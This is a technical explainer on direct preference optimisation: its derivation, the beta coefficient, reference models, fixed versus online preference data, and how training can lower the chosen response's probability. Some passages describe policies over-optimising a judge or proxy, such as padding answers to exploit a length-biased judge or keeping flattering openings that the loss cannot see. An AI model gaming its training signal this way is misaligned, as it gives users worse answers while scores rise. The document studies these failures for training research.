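# Direct preference optimisation as an alignment stage: fixed preference data, beta, the reference model and likelihood displacement

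## Preference training and the terms it uses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a judgement by a person or another model of which response is better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning, which developers had until then used to bring a model's answers into line with what people prefer.

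Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is one method of preference training, which is a stage of post-training. Post-training follows pretraining on a very large body of text, which leaves a model that continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning on example responses, preference training on comparisons between responses, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

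### The probability of a response

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To generate a response, software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

The same machinery gives a probability to any response at all, including one that somebody else wrote. Feed in the prompt and the response, read off the probability of each token given everything before it, and multiply:

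P(response | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a response whose four tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.216. Researchers in preference training call a model a policy when they treat it as a distribution over responses, and they write π(y | x) for the probability of response y to prompt x.

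Products like this shrink quickly. A response of 300 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹, far too small for the 32-bit numbers computers commonly use. Training code therefore uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The four-token response has a log-probability of −1.53, and the 300-token response about −208. Log-probabilities are never positive, and values closer to zero indicate more likely responses. A response whose log-probability falls by 2.3 becomes ten times less likely. Each additional token lowers the sum, so a long response usually has a much lower log-probability than a short one, whatever its quality.

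Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses this quantity directly. The developer collects prompts with good responses, and training minimises the negative log-probability of those responses, token by token. The loss excludes the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to answer queries rather than write them. In Lambert's example, a pretrained model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with similar questions, while a model after SFT answers that it is Paris.

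Training on comparisons has two advantages over SFT. SFT teaches the model to copy every example, so its data can't show the model which responses to avoid. Good examples are also laborious to write, and Rafailov and colleagues note that people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to produce an expert one.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. In the original procedure, the SFT model writes both responses and a human labeller picks one. Today another model often does the labelling. Many DPO experiments use UltraFeedback, a dataset for which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts, collected four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 score every response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In the usual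 paired version, described in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), the response with the highest overall score is the chosen one, and one of the other three, picked at random, is the rejected one. The pair doesn't record whether the rejected response was nearly as good as the chosen one or far worse.

To learn from pairs, one needs an assumption about how preferences arise. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of a labeller preferring response A to response B depends on the two rewards:

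P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, the difference is 1 and the labeller prefers A about 73% of the time. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same 73%. The probability depends only on the difference, so comparisons between responses to one prompt cannot determine the absolute level of their rewards, a fact DPO relies on.

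Assuming that each response has a single score is convenient, but such a score cannot represent circular preferences, in which people favour A over B, B over C and C over A. It also cannot represent groups of people who want different things. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, observe that treating all labellers as one often biases the model towards the majority's preferences.

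A reward model puts the Bradley-Terry formula to work. It is a language model with one small extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward, for a prompt and response together. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

averaged over the pairs. When the chosen response scores one point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31; when it scores one point below, the loss is 1.31. The gradient therefore pushes hardest on pairs that the reward model currently ranks the wrong way round.

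The resulting scores are useful but far from exact. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback and other public preference data, and it picked the response humans preferred in 71% of cases, averaged over four human-labelled datasets. Some of the remaining 29% is noise in the human labels. Still, any method that optimises hard for such a model's scores will also favour responses that the model wrongly scores highly.

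### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes the SFT model and trains it to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022: SFT, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning. The last step maximises

(average reward of the policy's responses) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The averages run over the training prompts. The second term penalises moving away from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT model.

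Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The log-ratio for a single response is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. It is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if less likely. The KL divergence in the objective is the average log-ratio over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when the policy puts a lot of probability on responses to which the reference model assigns little.

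A toy case shows what the coefficient beta (β) does. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. A policy that matches the reference model has an average reward of 0.5 and no penalty. A policy that gives A a probability of 0.9 has an average reward of 0.9 and a KL divergence of 0.37 from the reference model. With beta at 0.1, the penalty (beta times the divergence) is 0.04, which leaves a total of 0.86, so the second policy scores higher. With beta at 2, the penalty is 0.74 and the second policy's total drops to 0.16, below the 0.5 from matching the reference model.

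Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalising movement away from the reference model, even towards higher rewards. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it saw in training, so a policy that drifts far enough will reach responses whose high scores are meaningless. Without the penalty, the policy may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

The usual optimiser, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model and the KL penalty, and raises the probability of those that score higher than expected. A clipping rule keeps each update small. PPO needs another network, the critic, to estimate the expected score, so a training run uses the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. DPO optimises the same objective with only the policy and the reference model, and without generating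 any text during training.

### Whose responses, and when

Dropping the sampling step changes what the model learns from, and two pairs of terms describe the change. People often run them together.

In preference training, a model learns from judgements about which of two responses is better. The data are on-policy if the model being trained wrote both responses, so that the judgements apply to what it actually produces. They are off-policy if the responses came from another source, such as a different model. Training is offline if the judgements were all collected before it began, and online if the model's new responses are judged as training proceeds.

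A fixed preference dataset can consist entirely of the model's own responses. A developer can sample two responses to every prompt from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, have them all labelled, and then run DPO on the result. This training is offline because the dataset is fixed, even though every response came from the model being trained. As training changes the policy, the responses in the dataset become less representative of what it would now generate.

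Authors differ on whether such data count as "on-policy". *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the strict sense from reinforcement learning, in which both responses must come from the policy as it stands at that training step. By that definition, a fixed dataset becomes off-policy after the first update, even if the SFT model generated all of it. Lambert reports a broader use in work on preference training, which includes samples from the checkpoint that enters the preference stage. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert describes a still broader sense, used for some datasets of late 2024, in which only some of the responses come from the model being trained, mixed into a larger pool from other models. The meaning of a finding that on-policy data helped therefore depends on which sense the study uses.

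*Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) finds that "online" also has no agreed definition. It follows the common convention that RLHF is online and DPO offline, but notes that some researchers class RLHF as offline too if its reward model stays frozen. Some arrangements fall between the two. For example, a developer can run DPO on one batch of samples, draw a new batch from the updated model, label it, and repeat. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that this is strictly only partly online, since the data arrive in batches between updates.

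Online training can also be off-policy. Guo and colleagues noted in early 2024 that this was possible but rarely done. It has since become more common, at least in reinforcement learning, where many large training runs save time by generating responses on some machines while others update the model. The responses therefore come from an out-of-date version of the model. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such training in *Stable Asynchrony*, with samples up to 128 update steps old.

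Ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback is offline, because the responses were written before training began, and off-policy, because other models wrote them. Guo and colleagues compared responses from GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, with responses from Google's much stronger PaLM 2 S. GPT-2 Large assigned clearly lower log-probabilities to the PaLM 2 S responses than to its own. A policy that trains on another model's text is learning about responses it would seldom produce.

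### Scoring the result

Many DPO experiments report results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answers with its own, and the results are summarised as a win rate. This judge tends to prefer longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for detail. The paper corrects for this with a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives a length-controlled win rate, which rose only from 41.9% to 51.6% in the same test.

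Single verdicts from a model judge are unreliable. When Guo and colleagues compared two Google models with human raters on three datasets, each model's verdicts matched the humans' about 70% of the time. Averages over many instructions are more reliable. AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled ranking of models has a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models. But averaging doesn't remove a bias shared by the training labels and the judge. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and a closely related model judges AlpacaEval 2, so a policy that learns GPT-4's preferences from UltraFeedback will probably score higher on AlpacaEval 2, whether or not people would prefer its responses.

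In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), training one model with DPO on the original UltraFeedback pairs raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 0.083 to 0.155. Its score stayed at 0.71 on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a word limit, so a gain on one benchmark is weak evidence of general improvement.

Once a developer has chosen DPO, the results depend mostly on the answers to four questions. What do the preference pairs cover, and what happens to the responses they leave out? Why can the chosen response become less likely during training, and when does that do harm? How strongly does beta keep the policy close to the reference model? Which model should serve as the reference?

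## The DPO loss: derivation and one training step

DPO starts from the RLHF objective, average reward minus the KL penalty. Earlier work had derived a formula for the policy that maximises this objective, but it contains a sum over every possible response, which makes it very hard to use with a language model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula so that the sum cancels, leaving a loss that training code can compute from preference pairs. The derivation has four steps, each with its own assumptions.

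### Step 1: find the optimal policy

Take one prompt x, and suppose that every response y has a reward r(x, y). The KL divergence is the policy's average log-ratio, so the objective is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Dividing by −β turns the problem into a minimisation, and writing r/β as the logarithm of exp(r/β) merges the two terms. The best policy minimises the average of

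log { π(y | x) / [π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)] }

This is almost a KL divergence. The denominator is the reference model's probability for each response, multiplied by a factor that grows with the response's reward. These products don't add up to 1, so they aren't yet a probability distribution. Dividing them by their total, the partition function Z(x), makes them one:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

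Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The policy does not affect Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The optimal policy is therefore π*.

In the earlier example, the reference model gives equal probability to two responses to a prompt, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0. With beta at 2, the formula multiplies A's probability by e^0.5, or 1.65, and leaves B's unchanged. Dividing by the total then gives A a probability of 0.62. With beta at 0.1, the factor is e^10, about 22,000, and A's probability is 0.99995.

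The argument requires a positive beta and a reference model that gives every response nonzero probability. It also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, which no real network can do. Z(x) still cannot be computed in practice because it is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^1500 responses of 300 tokens.

### Step 2: solve for the reward

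Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term, beta times the log-ratio, is the implicit reward. The second term depends on the prompt but is the same for every response to it. In the example with beta at 2, the implicit rewards are 0.44 for A and −0.56 for B. Adding the second term, 0.56, to each gives the original rewards of 1 and 0.

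Under the same assumptions as in step 1, Rafailov and colleagues prove that for every reward function, there is exactly one implicit reward that differs from it by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Adding such an amount changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy, so DPO loses nothing important by considering only implicit rewards.

### Step 3: substitute into the Bradley-Terry model

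Only the difference between two responses' rewards matters in the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log [π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] )

The right-hand side can now be computed for any given policy, because it involves the probabilities of only two responses. In the example, the implicit rewards differ by 1, which gives the same 73% preference for A as the original rewards.

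The new assumption is that labellers' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version for rankings of several responses, using the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists. The partition function cancels in that version too.

### Step 4: fit the policy to the labels

The optimal policy π* is unknown, so the last step puts the trainable policy π in its place and adjusts it until it makes the observed preferences as probable as possible. That means minimising

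loss = −log σ( β × relative margin )

averaged over the pairs, where the relative margin is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's log-ratio. This is the loss of an ordinary reward model with the implicit reward in place of the network's score. It is a classification loss, because it measures how well the implicit rewards predict which of two responses the labeller chose.

This loss has its minimum at π* only if the network can represent π* and the pairs are numerous and varied enough to determine it.

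### One training step

A training step takes a batch of pairs, runs the policy over each chosen and rejected response, and adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each. It needs the same two sums from the reference model for each pair. These never change, so code can compute them once in advance, which Lambert estimates in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training cuts peak memory use by about half. The four sums for each pair give the relative margin and hence the loss, which the optimiser uses to update the policy. Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1, batches of 64 and a learning rate of one millionth by default.

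Suppose that beta is 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected response −45. The rejected response is then e^5, or about 148, times as likely as the chosen one under the reference model. After some training, the policy's log-probabilities are −48 and −49. The chosen response's log-ratio is −48 − (−50) = 2 and the rejected response's is −49 − (−45) = −4, so the relative margin is 6, which becomes 0.6 when multiplied by beta. The implied probability of the labeller's choice is σ(0.6) = 0.65, and the loss is −log 0.65, or about 0.44.

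At the start of training the policy usually equals the reference model, so every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. Giving each label a probability of one half produces the same loss. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) uses this value as a baseline. The amount by which a pair's loss falls below log 2 is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for the label to one half. In the worked example this ratio has risen to 1.29.

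The gradient shows what the update does:

∇loss = −β × w × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

w = σ( implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen ) = σ( −β × relative margin )

Training moves against the gradient, so the expression in square brackets pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected response's down. The weight w scales this push. It is the probability, under the implicit rewards, that the labeller would have made the opposite choice, so it is large when the rewards rank the pair wrongly. In the example, w is σ(−0.6), or about 0.35, down from 0.5 at the start. It would be 0.65 at a margin of −6 and 0.007 at a margin of 50, where the pair would contribute almost nothing further.

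Without this weight, training can keep lowering the log-probability of rejected responses indefinitely, since a log-probability has no lower bound. Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. On a summarisation task, the resulting model produced strings such as "when when when when" instead of summaries.

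### The same loss from a very different policy

Now take a second policy, with log-probabilities of −60 for the chosen response and −61 for the rejected one.

| | Reference model | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of chosen response | −50 | −48 | −60 |
| Log-probability of rejected response | −45 | −49 | −61 |
| Log-ratio of chosen response | 0 | 2 | −10 |
| Log-ratio of rejected response | 0 | −4 | −16 |
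| Relative margin | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Gradient weight | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The two policies have the same loss and the same gradient weight, but the first makes the chosen response about 7 times more likely than the reference model does, while the second makes it about 22,000 times less likely. The second policy reaches the same loss because it lowers the probability of the rejected response even more. A developer who watches only the loss or the margin can't tell these cases apart, so it is worth logging the chosen response's log-probability separately.

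This also happens in practice. Lambert describes a DPO run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin widened while the log-probability of the chosen responses could still drift down. The gradient pushes the chosen response's probability up, but both responses share the same network parameters, so an update that lowers the rejected response's probability can also lower the chosen one's.

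### Where the assumptions break down

Step 1 allowed the policy to be any distribution. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so it can't set each probability independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the reward closest to the true one among those the network can express. The measure of closeness depends on how often each comparison occurs in the data.

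The example has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities in the proportions e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so all three are equally likely at θ = 0. Most of the preference pairs compare A with C, and A usually wins. Raising A's probability relative to C's requires increasing θ, which lowers the probability of B, the best response. At θ = 0.1 the probabilities are about 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33, and the average reward has dropped from 2 to 1.97. This can happen with any number of labels, even though they are all drawn from the true rewards. The example proves that the failure is possible, but doesn't show how common it is in models with billions of parameters, which are much more flexible.

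RLHF has the opposite weakness, since its separate reward model may be unable to represent the true reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy network can represent the optimal policy, both methods reach the same optimum. If the reward model can but the policy network cannot, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If the policy network can but the reward model cannot, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. This last case is realistic, since InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and its largest policy had 175 billion. If neither can, neither method is consistently better.

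Shi and colleagues construct a task that favours RLHF over DPO when data is limited, even though both networks are adequate. The reward depends on only a few of many features. A reward model can exploit that sparsity, so its error grows mainly with the number of features that matter, whereas DPO's error grows with the total number.

Another objection is that the optimal policy itself can favour the rejected response. According to the formula in step 1, the optimal policy's log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses equals the reference model's gap plus the reward difference divided by beta. In the worked example, the reference gap is −5. With a true reward difference of 0.6 and beta at 0.1, the optimal gap is −5 + 6 = 1, the same as for both policies in the table. With a true difference of 0.3, the optimal gap is −2, so the optimal policy still gives the rejected response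 about 7 times the probability of the chosen one.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two methods optimise different objectives in such cases, so they are equivalent only with a good enough reference model. The algebra seems to support a weaker conclusion. The substitution in step 3 needs only the reward difference, and the formula gives that correctly whichever response the optimal policy favours. The paper also notes that RLHF, too, favours the rejected response in these cases. Its condition is still useful because it identifies when reaching the optimum of the shared objective is not enough to put the better response first.

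### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The first was a controlled comparison in which GPT-2 Large had to continue the openings of film reviews with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. After SFT on film reviews, the model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and comparing the classifier's scores within each set of four gave six preference pairs.

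They then made 22 training runs across several methods, varying how far each method allowed the policy to move. For DPO they used betas of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. Every 100 steps they measured both the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model, because a method can often gain a slightly higher reward by diverging much further. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier's scores, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain the whole gap. Since both methods pursue the same objective, the result suggests that PPO optimised it poorly in these runs.

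The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using human preference labels from an earlier project. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with ones written by people. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO 57%. PPO's win rate fell sharply at higher temperatures, while DPO's fell less. Training the SFT model further on the chosen summaries did not significantly improve it.

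In a direct comparison, human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when its instructions asked for a precise and concise summary, but only 47% of the time when they omitted concision. Changing GPT-4's instructions changed which method won, so the four-point difference in the main result deserves little weight.

Rafailov and colleagues tested the same two models on unfamiliar text by having them summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Both models lost most comparisons against the reference summaries, but DPO won more often than PPO. Their win rates were 0.36 and 0.26 at temperature 0, and 0.31 and 0.23 at temperature 0.25. DPO's lead was larger than on Reddit posts, although PPO had trained on additional unlabelled posts.

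The third task was single-turn dialogue, using Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations. DPO improved on the dataset's chosen responses and roughly matched a method that needs much more computation, which samples 128 responses to each prompt and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. The comparison with PPO was not useful because the publicly available PPO model that was tested did no better than the base model.

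These experiments showed that DPO worked and could compete with the PPO implementations then available to academic researchers. They couldn't show which method was better in general, and researchers have since run broader comparisons. The paper also emphasised that DPO needed almost no tuning, but Lambert recalls that it took people until about autumn 2023 to find data and settings that made it work well.

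### Open questions from the original paper

Rafailov and colleagues left several questions open, including how a DPO policy generalises to unfamiliar inputs compared with a policy trained on an explicit reward model. The news test was encouraging, but they called for a more comprehensive study.

Most later evidence concerns how accurately the implicit reward ranks responses. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that the implicit reward fitted the training data about as well as an explicit reward model but was less accurate on data from other sources. Across five such settings, its accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

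Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced part of the gap to wording. They trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. On unseen UltraFeedback pairs, the explicit models ranked 75% correctly and the implicit ones 65%. After GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the responses, accuracy was 67% and 60%, respectively. But on mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both, the implicit models ranked 72% correctly and the explicit ones 62%.

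This happens because the two rewards change differently during training. An explicit reward model scores the network's internal representation of a response, which tends to be similar for responses that mean the same thing. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and making one phrasing more likely can make another phrasing of the same answer less likely. In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model to prefer a few responses that expressed agreement over a few that expressed disagreement. Both ranked those responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

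It is less clear what we can infer from this about the text a DPO policy writes. In another test by Razin and colleagues, models had to recognise a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to its start. The implicit reward models identified correct routes with 99% accuracy on new examples, but the same models could not generate a single correct one.

The other question was whether DPO suffers from over-optimisation, in which continued training improves the measured objective but makes the responses worse. Rafailov and colleagues had noticed a slight decline late in the dialogue runs and wondered whether this was an example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found clear evidence of the effect. The researchers trained Pythia models of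 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of beta. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the summaries' win rate, as judged by GPT-4, first rose and then fell. Runs with a weak KL constraint often peaked after a quarter of the first pass through the data. Neither the DPO loss nor the implicit reward's ranking accuracy reliably indicated which checkpoint wrote the best summaries.

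## What a fixed set of pairs leaves undetermined

The DPO gradient for a pair contains only the log-probabilities of that pair's two responses. A policy can write an enormous number of other responses, to prompts of every kind, and the loss has no term for any of them. Nothing in the loss therefore lowers the probability of a harmful one or raises the probability of one that is better than everything in the dataset.

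RLHF starts from the same pairs, so its reward model also has no labels for responses outside them. But unlike DPO, RLHF has a second stage that samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, however imperfectly, and applies the KL penalty to them.

### Four kinds of absence

A software company training a support assistant might sample two answers to each of several thousand customer questions and have its staff choose between them. Behaviour can be missing from these pairs for four reasons.

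The simplest gap in a fixed set of pairs is a response that nobody sampled. For example, a customer asks how to cancel a subscription, and the pair for that question compares a clear answer with a curt one. The SFT model sometimes invents a telephone number when asked this, but neither sampled answer contains one. Training on the pair rewards clarity and gives no direct signal about invented numbers. Adding more pairs is a slow way to cover rare faults. A fault that occurs in 1 response in 1,000 appears about once in 500 pairs, and the label helps only if the staff member labelling the pair notices the fault and the other answer lacks it.

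The dataset may lack an entire kind of prompt. If every question in it is in English, no answer to a Portuguese question enters the loss, so training affects the model's Portuguese answers only through what it generalises from the English pairs.

Some faults appear only during training, after the staff have labelled the pairs. If the chosen answers are usually the longer ones, the policy may learn to pad its answers until they are longer than any in the dataset. The gradient weight changes during training, but it depends only on how the policy ranks the responses in the dataset, so it doesn't reflect the padding. Someone reading fresh samples would notice the padding within minutes, and an online method could label those samples and train on them.

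Finally, the fault may be in both responses. Suppose that both answers open with the same flattering sentence, u, and then continue differently, the chosen one with v₁ and the rejected one with v₂. The log-probability of each answer splits into two parts:

log π(u, v | x) = log π(u | x) + log π(v | x, u)

Subtracting the rejected answer's log-probability from the chosen one's gives

log π(v₁ | x, u) − log π(v₂ | x, u)

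The opening's term, log π(u | x), cancels for every setting of the parameters, so its gradient cancels exactly too. The same happens in the reference model's half of the margin. The loss on this pair would therefore be the same whether the policy opened every answer with the flattering sentence or almost none. The company would need pairs in which one answer flatters the customer and the other doesn't.

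When a fault appears later in both answers, its gradients don't cancel exactly, because different words precede it in each answer and give it a different probability. The two gradients may still largely oppose each other. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a heuristic argument of this kind in *P²-DPO* about models that read images. Developers often build preference pairs by correcting the text of a model's answer, so both versions rest on much the same visual evidence. The gradients for the parameters that process the image then tend to cancel, even when the fault lies in those parameters. Zhang, Li and colleagues instead have the model answer once from an enhanced image and once from a degraded one, so that the two answers rest on different visual evidence.

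### Three responses and one comparison

The loss can leave a lot undetermined, as a small example shows. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and beta is 1. Every pair in the dataset has A as the preferred response and B as the rejected one, so C is never compared with anything.

| | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL divergence from reference |
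|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0 |
| First policy | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.105 | 0.29 |
| Second policy | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.95 | 0.105 | 1.36 |

The relative margin is log(0.72/0.4) − log(0.08/0.4) = log 9 for the first policy and log(0.045/0.4) − log(0.005/0.4) = log 9 for the second. Both policies make A nine times as likely as B, and the loss depends only on that ratio, so it is the same for both. But the first policy answers A 72% of the time, while the second answers C 95% of the time.

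Each policy is the exact optimum of the RLHF objective for some set of rewards. Suppose that A's reward exceeds B's by 2.2. The first policy is then optimal if C's reward exceeds B's by 1.6, and the second is optimal if C's reward exceeds B's by 5.9. If C's reward is no higher than B's, the optimal policy gives C a probability below 0.05. Comparisons between A and B can't distinguish these possibilities, however many the dataset contains.

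*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version. Starting from any policy that minimises the DPO loss, one can multiply the probabilities of all listed responses to each prompt by a common factor and distribute the remaining probability among unlisted responses in any way. The resulting policy also minimises the loss. In the table, the factor is 0.0625, and C receives all the probability that A and B lose.

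A KL penalty on the policy's own samples would distinguish the two policies. Nearly all the second policy's samples are C, which it makes 4.75 times as likely as the reference model does, so its divergence is more than four times the first policy's. Beta in the DPO loss does not penalise this divergence, because it multiplies log-ratios only for responses in the pairs.

### Where the unlisted responses go

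Training tends to lead to some policies rather than others with equal loss. Suppose first that each response has its own adjustable score, and that its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Gradient descent on A-over-B pairs then raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. When A is nine times as likely as B, the probabilities of A, B and C are about 0.78, 0.09 and 0.13. C has lost a third of its probability only because the three must sum to 1.

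Responses in a language model share parameters, so an update for one also changes the probability of others. Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single pair. The chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, while unrelated responses barely changed in probability. A response that meant nearly the same as the chosen one also became noticeably more likely, although no pair contained it.

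DPO would be nearly useless if it did not generalise, since users almost never send prompts from the training set. It can even raise the probability of responses that are better than any in the data. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) built an artificial problem with 100 responses, each described by 16 numerical features that determined its reward. They drew 10,000 preference pairs from only 50 of the responses, leaving out the best one. DPO still raised the best response's probability, even while the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell. It had learned from the pairs which features were valuable, and the best response had those features.

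In another run, Song and colleagues used 500 responses with no shared features and drew pairs from half of them. The average probability of the other half rose, although those responses were as likely to have low rewards as high ones. In the three-response calculation above, the unlisted response became less likely. Unlisted responses can therefore move either way, and no label determines which. Whether the change helps depends on how well the similarities the model represents between responses match the ones people care about.

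### Which listed responses gain

Kim and colleagues derive a rule for how a single small gradient step changes a response's probability. The response's true win rate is how often labellers prefer it to the responses it is paired with in the dataset. Its implied win rate is the corresponding rate according to the policy's implicit rewards. The step raises the response's probability if the true win rate is above the implied one and lowers it if it is below. The change is proportional to the gap between the two rates and to how often the response appears in the data, so a response that appears in no pair keeps the same probability.

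DPO adjusts a response's probability to bring its implied win rate closer to its win rate in the data. At the start of training every implied win rate is 50%, so a response that wins 70% of its comparisons gains probability. If its implied win rate later overshoots to 80%, it loses probability. A response that wins only 30% of its comparisons gains probability if its implied win rate is 20%.

In ordinary datasets, each response usually appears in a single pair, so a chosen response has an observed win rate of 100%. The implied rate never quite reaches 100%, so under the rule the chosen response should become more likely at every step. In real runs, however, chosen responses often become less likely. The rule leaves out the effect that an update for one response has on another, and when Kim and colleagues took a step on many pairs at once, the probabilities of many chosen responses fell. It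 also leaves out the requirement that all the probabilities add up to 1, which was enough to move C in the example. The rule is best read as a description of the labels' direct effect, to which a network adds indirect effects.

### How much coverage DPO needs

Reinforcement learning theory has a name for how well a dataset represents the responses that a policy may produce: coverage. Song and colleagues use it to compare DPO with RLHF when the responses in the pairs come from the reference model. Their strongest condition, global coverage, requires a constant C such that

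π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C

for every possible policy, prompt and response. Since a policy could put all its probability on any one response, C must be at least 1 divided by the smallest probability that the reference model gives to any response.

Under this condition they prove an upper bound on how far DPO falls short:

J(π*) − J(π_DPO) = O(C × √ε)

J is the RLHF objective, π* is the optimal policy, and ε is the implicit reward's average squared error on responses drawn from the reference model. The argument is that no policy produces a response more than C times as often as the reference model does, so an implicit reward that is accurate on the reference model's responses can't be too inaccurate on the trained policy's.

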